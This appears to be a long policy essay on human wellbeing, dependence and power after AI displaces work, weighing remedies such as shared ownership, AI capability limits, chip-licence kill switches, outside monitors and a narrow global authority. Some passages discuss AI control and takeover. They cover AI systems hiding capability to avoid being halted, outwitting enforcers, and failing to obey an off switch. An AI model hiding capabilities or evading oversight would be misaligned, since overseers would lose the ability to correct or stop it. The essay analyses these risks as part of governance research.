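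People apparently don't get used to unemployment as they do to many other misfortunes. *Unemployment, (re)employment and wellbeing* (What Works Wellbeing, 2017) cites a study that followed 24,000 people in Germany and found that, on average, their life satisfaction did not recover after they became unemployed. Daily mood may suffer much less. Chan and colleagues cite research in which unemployed people felt about as good from day to day as people with jobs, because they spent more time on leisure and many people do not enjoy working. A hedonist could therefore conclude that unemployment does little harm, while someone who goes by people's own judgement of their lives would conclude that it does a lot.

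*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in Bangladesh that separated the effects of having a job from the effects of the income. The researchers randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups. One group walked around the camp recording what their neighbours were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, about three days a week, for two months. Another received the same money without the job, and a control group received only a small fee for answering surveys.

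The workers' score on an index of psychological wellbeing rose by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. Depression among the workers fell by 0.24 standard deviations, close to the 0.26 gap between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. After eight weeks, 69 per cent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

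The benefit seems to have come from the refugees feeling valuable to their families. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that it came from company or from serving the community. They also warn against generalizing too far, because the refugees could not legally work and spent about eight waking hours a day idle. Two months of part-time work may do more for someone in a camp than for someone with hobbies and many friends.

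Lottery prizes are the reverse case, because they bring money without removing the role. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is about two points on the survey's 0-to-10 scale, that is less than a tenth of a point. The gain did not fade with time, but the effects on happiness and mental health were too small to distinguish from zero.

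Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89 per cent of winners kept working in several American and Swedish studies, including one in which the average prize was $7.2 million in 2026 dollars. Many used the money to take longer holidays or work shorter hours. This shows that people value something about work besides the pay, though some may have stayed because all their friends had jobs.

Cash transfers help most where people are poor, but the average effect is modest. Joel McGuire and colleagues (2022) combined 45 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found that transfers raised wellbeing by about 0.1 standard deviations. Eva Vivalt, Sarah Miller and colleagues ran a US trial that gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients' mental health improved compared with a control group's in the first year, but the gain had disappeared by the second.

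Retirement gives the most encouraging evidence. In large American surveys that Chan and colleagues review, more than 90 per cent of retirees were satisfied with their lives. One study followed people through retirement and found that wellbeing hardly changed for about 70 per cent, dipped and recovered for 25 per cent, and steadily improved for 5 per cent. The study left out people who died within about eight years of retiring, which may have made the results look better. Early retirement seems to speed up the decline of memory and other mental abilities.

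The main difference between retirees and the unemployed may be choice. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel they were forced out of work, and their wellbeing falls much as it does for people who lose their jobs. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than mothers who worked only for the money and would have preferred to be at home.

Retirees have also had a career. The teacher can look back on thirty years of teaching, but her neighbours' children might never have a job, so we can't learn from studies of retirement how they would get on.

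### Losing work alone and losing it together

People who lose their jobs while everyone else keeps theirs also lose status, and that loss of status seems to account for much of the harm of unemployment. In a German study that Chan and colleagues describe, unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement age and could call themselves retired, even though their income and daily routine hardly changed. In a British study, unemployment did less psychological harm to people whose partners, or many others in their region, were also out of work.

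If AI ended most jobs within a few years, a plumber who lost his job might feel less ashamed than if he were the only man on his street without work. He would feel worse if AI replaced plumbers and left everyone else employed for another twenty years. A gradual transition might therefore be harder on the people it affects first, though it would give governments more time to organise support.

Losing a job still does practical harm when many others lose theirs too. Chan and colleagues note that job loss raises mortality more where local unemployment is high. In the Austrian village of Marienthal, most families lost their income when a textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda and colleagues found that people became apathetic and borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read.

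But Marienthal's families were also very poor, so their experience doesn't show what happens when everyone stops working and stays rich. No society has yet tried that, including the Gulf states. Chan and colleagues report that state employees in Arab countries were happier than private-sector workers, but their governments had given them secure, well-paid jobs with light workloads, so they still had a role.

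People could probably replace some of what work gives them without much effort. Among older adults, the benefits of volunteering appear at one hour a week and grow little beyond two. Someone who is provided for could easily find two hours a week, as long as there was still volunteering that AI systems didn't do better. Given these findings, people in the teacher's position could plausibly score well above 4 for purpose. The lower score allows for people who would have chosen to work and people who have never had the chance to.

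### Provision that others can withdraw

If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that an AI company would stop paying the teacher's dividend, she would have a one-in-three chance of losing it within forty years. That risk matters even while she is still being paid. A Swedish study summarised in *Income, Self-Rated Health, and Morbidity* found that losing income affected people's health more than gaining it, and that unstable incomes were associated with worse health whether they rose or fell.

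Dependence also makes it harder to leave. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that women with their own money are more able to end unhappy marriages, but no more likely to divorce if they are happily married. After a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45 per cent, and men's by 21 per cent.

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which takes its name from the Roman republic, object to such dependence even if the payments never stop. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices whenever it likes, whether or not it ever does. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but he has to keep the master in a good mood. The teacher might similarly avoid criticising the company that pays her dividend, although nobody has threatened her. On this view, she would be unfree even if the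 company had a perfect record and no wish to harm her.

The obvious reply is that many people already live like this, often happily.

Children depend completely on their parents, but most parents love their children, and courts can remove a child from parents who don't. Children also grow up, while unaugmented people might always depend on AI systems.

*Retirees* live on pensions that a government could cut. Ephram Nestor paid into American Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension in 1960, ruling that he had no property right to the money. Such cases are rare because retirees vote. In 2016 Alaska's governor halved the yearly payment that residents receive from the state's oil fund. The courts allowed it, but two years later Alaskans elected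 a governor who had promised larger payments.

Small states survive next to neighbours that could conquer them. Iceland has no army. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out within seven months. The coalition wanted to protect its oil supply and also had reason to discourage other invasions. This is a point in favour of a pluralist world, because a weak party there can appeal to one strong party for protection against another.

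These cases show that dependence can be tolerable if the weaker party has some remedy, such as a vote, a court or another protector, but not that goodwill alone is enough. People who were provided for but had lost all these remedies would be worse off than any ordinary retiree.

Thomas Simpson (2017) raised a different difficulty for republicans. A large enough group of citizens could always combine against any one person, so by Pettit's definition nobody is ever free from domination. The best response is probably to treat domination as a matter of degree. The teacher is in a weaker position if one manager can stop her income this afternoon than if stopping it would take a public vote and a year's notice.

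### A singleton that protects people

A protective singleton would remove some of this insecurity. No rival could force it to cut spending on people, so the teacher's house would be safe from bidders as long as the singleton wanted her to keep it. But nobody could protect her from the singleton. If the singleton were a democratic world republic, people could vote to correct its mistakes, and it would deserve a much higher score for "say" than the 1 in the table.

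The greatest danger is that the singleton's values are wrong and nobody can change them. If the great powers of 1750 had set up a permanent world authority, it would probably have protected slavery. A singleton built with today's best intentions might contain an error that people would recognise only a century later. For example, it might maximise reported satisfaction by gradually training people to want very little.

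Suppose any design for a society has a 20 per cent chance of containing a terrible moral mistake. Under a singleton, there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone lives with such a mistake permanently. With ten independent societies, the chance that all ten are terrible is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one is terrible is 89 per cent. On average, a fifth of humanity lives in a terrible society in both cases.

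Pluralism therefore improves average well-being only if people can leave the bad societies or if those societies learn from the better ones. People can leave only if another society will let them in, and a society has less reason to admit people whose work it does not need.

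## What could keep such a world friendly, and at what price

Supporting everyone could become very cheap. The world now produces roughly $120 trillion a year, or about $14,500 a person. If output grew a hundredfold, a tax of 1 per cent could pay everyone today's average, and a tax of 5 per cent could pay the retired teacher more than $70,000 a year.

But as Mohseni points out, a low price doesn't give anybody a reason to pay it. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid to poor ones, whose citizens can't vote in the donor countries. In 2024 the main donors together spent 0.33 per cent, and only four countries met the target.

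The example also assumes that everything gets cheaper at the same rate. Suppose today's world income is 100 units and people spend 10 of them on land and energy. Output then rises to 10,000 units, the supply of land and energy stays the same, and buyers still spend a tenth of their income on them. The same land and energy now cost 1,000 units. Giving everyone today's living standard takes those 1,000 units plus 90 for everything else, which is about 11 per cent of output instead of 1 per cent. If people could manage with a quarter of the land and energy, it would take 3.4 per cent.

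Energy supply can grow for a while, so the real figure might be lower. Even so, a fixed dollar payment would protect people poorly. A government could instead tie payments to rents and power prices, or provide homes directly. Singapore's government owns most of the country's land, and nearly four-fifths of residents live in flats built by its housing agency.

### Shared ownership and guaranteed incomes

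A guaranteed income would make up for lost wages, and shared ownership would give property to people who have none. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests that governments tax AI companies and put part of the money into a fund that would hold shares in the companies and pay dividends to the public. He also wants AI assistants to have a legal duty to put their users first. The teacher's AI assistant then couldn't take a commission from a lender for talking her into a mortgage.

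Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that if everyone's AI adviser earns about the same return, each person's share of total wealth will stay where it was when human work stopped paying. This implies that ownership must spread before then.

A one-off gift of shares might not last either, if new companies keep diluting established owners, as *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts. A fund that received a tenth of the shares in every new company would avoid this, because its stake in the economy would approach a tenth however often new companies replaced old ones.

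Sweden tried something similar. In the 1970s the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies give employee-controlled funds new shares worth 20 per cent of their profits each year. Business owners fought the plan, parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election. Shared ownership therefore needs continuing political support, and people may have less power to defend it once nobody needs their work.

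Owners can also sell too soon. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many people sold theirs cheaply. A stake that nobody can sell or borrow against would prevent this. Shared ownership does little to reduce pluralism unless one fund gains a large enough share of every company for its managers to control them all.

### Joining the machines

Money alone does not give people a say. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that even if AI neither kills people nor serves a dictator, it could leave them with no more influence than pets. If superintelligent minds are going to run the world, he would prefer them to be human, and he thinks researchers should explore perhaps ten ways to achieve this. In his keynote, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge thinks brains could be linked directly to AI, partly because both represent the world in somewhat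 similar ways.

Augmentation might keep the people who accept it useful, help them understand the systems that govern them, and let them communicate fast enough to join in cooperation among AI systems. It would have to arrive before AI could manage without people. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that it would, since brain interfaces are developing slowly. He also compared a human-AI hybrid to an aeroplane built around a bird. The bird would only slow the plane down, so airlines would leave it out.

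Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, while much of intelligence consists of handling other people, which human minds evolved to do. He said AI developers are already building a plane around a bird, because they train their models on what people have written. This reply is good for the present but weak for the long run, because a model that has learned from human writing doesn't need a human connected to it. Buterin granted that competition might eventually remove the human part. A law could forbid AI from operating without people, but then people would be relying on the law more than on the implants.

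Unaugmented people might benefit from their neighbours' implants. A neighbour who could follow the reasoning of the city's budget system could explain it to the teacher and object on her behalf. But if most residents had implants, employers might require them, and the council might make decisions too fast for unaugmented members to follow. People who refused implants would also lose allies, since the most influential residents would no longer share their problems. If the fusion of people and machines speeds up, as Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expects, those who refuse could be at a serious disadvantage.

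This remedy need not reduce pluralism at first. It could do so later, if linked minds kept merging until only one remained.

### Limits on what AI may be

Aguirre would keep people necessary by limiting AI instead of changing people. He distinguishes three properties of an AI system: autonomy, generality and high capability. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, was highly capable but narrow. A small language model is general but not very capable. Aguirre would allow carefully managed systems with two of these properties, but none with all three.

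People would still have to connect the parts, set the aims and take responsibility for important decisions. This could fix several failures at once, because workers, taxpayers and officials would keep some of their leverage. Aguirre still expects AI to displace a great many workers over a period of years, which is one reason he also supports guaranteed incomes or assets.

Aguirre wants developers to give numerical guarantees, as engineers do in other fields where failures can kill. If an AI system failed to obey its off switch once in a million attempts, a city that switched systems off 10,000 times a day would see a failure about every 100 days. Mathematical proof can already guarantee simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help extend it to much larger ones.

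He wrote in 2025 that tools no stronger than the best systems at the time were probably manageable. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents could do research tasks that take a skilled person days, so companies may already have built systems near or beyond the limits he wanted. Those limits would therefore have to come very soon, and might require companies to withdraw some products.

Enforcement is the greatest weakness of this proposal, since anyone who secretly broke the rule could gain a large advantage. According to Hyperdimensional, limits of this sort would require surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale. That is probably too pessimistic about the largest training runs, because inspectors can find enormous data centres and count their chips, but the worry is fairer for later years, when training will need fewer chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing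 power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 550 in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more buildings, or chipmakers would have to build controls into the chips.

Delay would also lead to deaths if more powerful AI could have cured diseases sooner. Aguirre accepts this, but argues that people can still build such AI later, once they know how to do it safely. That is a strong argument about humanity's future, but people who are ill now may not live long enough to benefit.

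### AI systems designed to preserve people's power

Developers could also give AI systems the aim of keeping people powerful. Heitzig and Potham set out a way to do this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their AI would not need to know what anybody actually wanted. It would consider many things a person might want and estimate how likely the person would be to get each of them, with less credit for long delays. The person's power is then

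log₂ of the sum of (chance of attaining each possible goal)².

If the teacher could reach any one of four goals for certain, the sum would be 4 and her power 2 bits. If she had a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of eight goals, the sum would be 8 × ¼ = 2 and her power only 1 bit. Because the chances are squared, a few reliable options can give her more power than many doubtful ones.

The AI then combines everyone's scores in a way that favours the weakest. Suppose a company owner has 1,024 certain options, or 10 bits, and the teacher has 4 options, or 2 bits. With a simple choice of parameters, their combined score is 1.99. Giving the owner a thousand times as many options raises it by less than 0.01, but doubling the teacher's options raises it by about 1, so an AI with this aim would spend its effort on the teacher.

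Heitzig and Potham argue that such an AI would also tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, because these keep people's options open. If the approach worked, it would do most for people's political standing. But the paper is theoretical and leaves tests of the idea to a companion paper.

One difficulty is that the formula treats all goals alike. If an AI took away the teacher's vote on one yes-or-no question, it would halve her options, but under the formula it could more than make up for this by offering her four times as many kinds of wallpaper. The trade would count as a loss only if losing the vote closed off enough other things for her later.

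Customers may not want such a system either, so the law might have to require it. Governments could begin with police, tax and welfare systems, while officials can still run those services themselves.

If every AI system had exactly the same objective, the result might be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, even with thousands of developers. Millidge would prefer many AI systems with different but overlapping aims. If nearly all of them aimed for people to do reasonably well, they would have reason to unite against one that did not.

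### Bargains made while people can still refuse

Mohseni recommends that people use their leverage before it runs out. Governments should track how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as how capable AI is. They should obtain commitments about future treatment while they can still stop the handover, and keep some ability to impose losses afterwards. Decisions to halt AI should not depend on capability alone, because that would give capable systems a reason to hide it.

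He also recommends penalties at least as large as what an uncaring system saves by giving people nothing, and monitors from outside the population they monitor. These measures are meant to slow the loss of human leverage and stop competition from removing caring systems. Unlike a guaranteed income, they are meant to give AI systems or their owners a motive to keep paying people.

A threat to shut down a fixed fraction of all chips would keep its force as the AI economy grows, unlike a threat to damage one power station. Suppose a quarter of AI output depended on chips that stopped unless a public body renewed their licences every month. AI systems that didn't care about people or need their work would still gain by handing over up to a quarter of all resources to keep those chips running. That would remain true if their output grew a thousandfold.

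The arrangement would fail if somebody made enough chips without the lock. It might also fail if hospitals and water pumps came to depend on the licensed chips, because the public body would then hardly dare to use its power. Whoever ran that body could also demand money or obedience for themselves. That risk is a practical reason to follow Mohseni's last recommendation, which is to ask who benefits from control of computing as well as whether it makes AI safer.

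A written promise is easier to obtain than to enforce. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, the enforcer has to be another AI system or a constraint inside the AI that made the promise. In the first case it matters whether the other system cares about people, and in the second people are relying on a form of alignment. Property rights for AI systems face a similar problem, because courts that protect both human and AI owners still need somebody to carry out their judgments. Commitments can give people time to solve alignment but can't replace it.

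### Making the world easier to defend

Buterin's programme of defensive technology would let people rely less on others for protection. He thinks free governments do better where defence is easier than attack, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. He told 80,000 Hours that he would like technology to make the rest of the world more like Switzerland in this respect.

His examples include solar power for every home, local food and vaccine production, and satellite internet that works when ground networks fail. Some of these would also help people who might otherwise be priced out. If the teacher had solar panels and a battery, she could still have power even if an AI company's demand for electricity raised her bill.

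He also imagines a plague that kills 45 per cent of those it infects and spreads from each person to 18 others. The outbreak would die out only if defences cut transmission by more than about 94 per cent. If air filters, ultraviolet lamps, early warnings from sewage tests and vaccines together cut it by 95 per cent, each patient would infect an average of 0.9 others and the outbreak would shrink. Buterin said many useful biodefence measures would require no authoritarian powers and would cost governments at most $5 billion.

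Defences like these support pluralism by making it harder for one group to conquer the rest and by weakening the case for giving a government emergency powers. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Drago and Laine, argues that people must harden the world against attack if they want to spread powerful technology widely. Building these defences is most useful before dangerous capabilities spread, so there is little reason to wait.

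Defence does not affect the price of land, though, and it gives nobody a reason to hire or support the teacher. It can also protect the wrong party, since a company that was hard to attack would also be hard to punish for running a forbidden system. Buterin is wary of military technology in particular, because the side that deserves help in one war may not deserve it in the next.

### A common authority with a few powers

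Taxes, chip licences and limits on AI all work badly if a company can escape them by moving abroad. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they operated. In 2025 the United States persuaded the other G7 countries to exempt American companies from important parts of the system. The strongest members of an agreement between independent powers can win exemptions while the weaker ones remain bound by it.

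A common authority could enforce a short list of rules, such as inspection of the largest data centres, a minimum payment to people, and a ban on seizing their homes. The nearest precedent is nuclear inspection, which Buterin thinks worked well because the inspectors had intrusive powers over a tightly limited subject. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a country's nuclear material but has no power over its schools or newspapers. The agency is weak, however, because it relies on governments to punish offenders. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI inspector would also have a harder task, because dangerous intelligence is much harder to define than enriched uranium.

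The authority need not be stronger than all the blocs together. Suppose power adds up and ten equal blocs face an authority that holds 20 per cent of the total. Each bloc has 8 per cent, so the authority could defeat any one of them, but all ten together could defeat the authority. The same would be true if the authority held any share between about 9 and 50 per cent. If a single bloc held 80 per cent of the power outside the authority, the range would narrow to between 44 and 50 per cent. An authority could manage with less if other blocs helped it, but it would still need to exist before one bloc pulled far ahead.

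Too little authority and too much are both dangerous. Suppose that unregulated competition had a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently ending people's good treatment, which comes to a 63 per cent chance over a century. If an authority cut that yearly chance to 0.3 per cent but had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of turning into a tyrannical singleton, the combined risk over a century would be 39 per cent. On these figures the authority would be worth having, but not if its own yearly risk were above 0.7 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a government that wanted more power would have good reason to exaggerate the danger of competition.

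Dividing the authority's powers would lower the risk that the authority itself poses. Suppose one office could stop the world's AI chips and had a 10 per cent chance of falling under somebody's control. If stopping the chips instead took any three of five offices, each with an independent 10 per cent chance, the risk of somebody gaining that power would drop from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The offices would need different AI advisers, because somebody might gain control of all five through a shared one. Powers that expired unless member countries renewed them would also reduce the risk.

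Friendliness probably requires some shared power to inspect, tax and punish even the strongest AI owners, because without it every other rule depends on their consent. This doesn't seem to require a world government with control over everything, but it would still reduce pluralism more than any other remedy here. It would be safest while several countries were still strong enough to leave.

### What governments and companies had agreed by late 2026

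In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Slower progress could keep leads short and give people more time while they are still needed. Later that month, six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with the White House that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Auditors could help detect systems that harm people, but the accord is voluntary, and detection without a penalty does not stop an uncaring system from outgrowing its rivals.

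State laws have more force. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The laws make it easier to see what companies are building, but California caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that earns tens of billions. Both states' laws concern catastrophic accidents and misuse, and don't give anyone an income or a share in AI.

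The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on what the White House calls superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that they agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Such a channel could prevent an accidental war, so it matters mainly for survival and for whether many independent powers remain.

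Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own. The agreement is relevant to the political test because a government that needs human officers still needs people who can refuse an order. Its value depends on details Bessent did not give, such as how long an officer has to decide, and it would not cover automated police at home.

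That day Trump also told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, while the dispute over American chip exports continued. A common authority with powers over both countries was therefore unlikely in the near future.

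These measures mostly address accidents, misuse and war. None of them would replace lost wages, protect people's access to land and energy, or require AI systems to include people in their cooperation. The larger proposals would go further:

| Proposal | Tests it could help with | When it must be in place | How it is most likely to fail | Effect on pluralism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared ownership and guaranteed incomes | Wages, property | Before most human work stops paying | A later government cancels it, or rents and energy prices outrun it | Small loss, unless one fund controls most companies |
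| Merging with AI | Need, politics and cooperation, for those who accept | Before AI can manage without people | AI without a human part outcompetes the hybrids | None at first; linked minds might become a singleton |
| Limits on autonomous, general and highly capable AI | Need, wages, politics | Now, or very soon | Somebody builds a forbidden system in secret | Moderate loss, because inspectors need wide access |
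| AI designed to preserve human power | Politics, selection | Before AI runs the main public services | Customers prefer AI that serves only them | None, unless all systems share one objective |
| Commitments, penalties and outside monitors | Need, selection | While people can still stop the handover | AI systems outwit the enforcer, or an owner captures it | Some loss, depending on who holds the switch |
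| Defensive technology | Many systems; also survival | Before dangerous capabilities spread | It protects offenders too, and cannot stop AI owners from outbidding people | Gain |
| Common authority with narrow powers | Property, politics, selection | Before one bloc can defeat the rest | The strongest member exempts itself, or the authority becomes a singleton | Largest loss |
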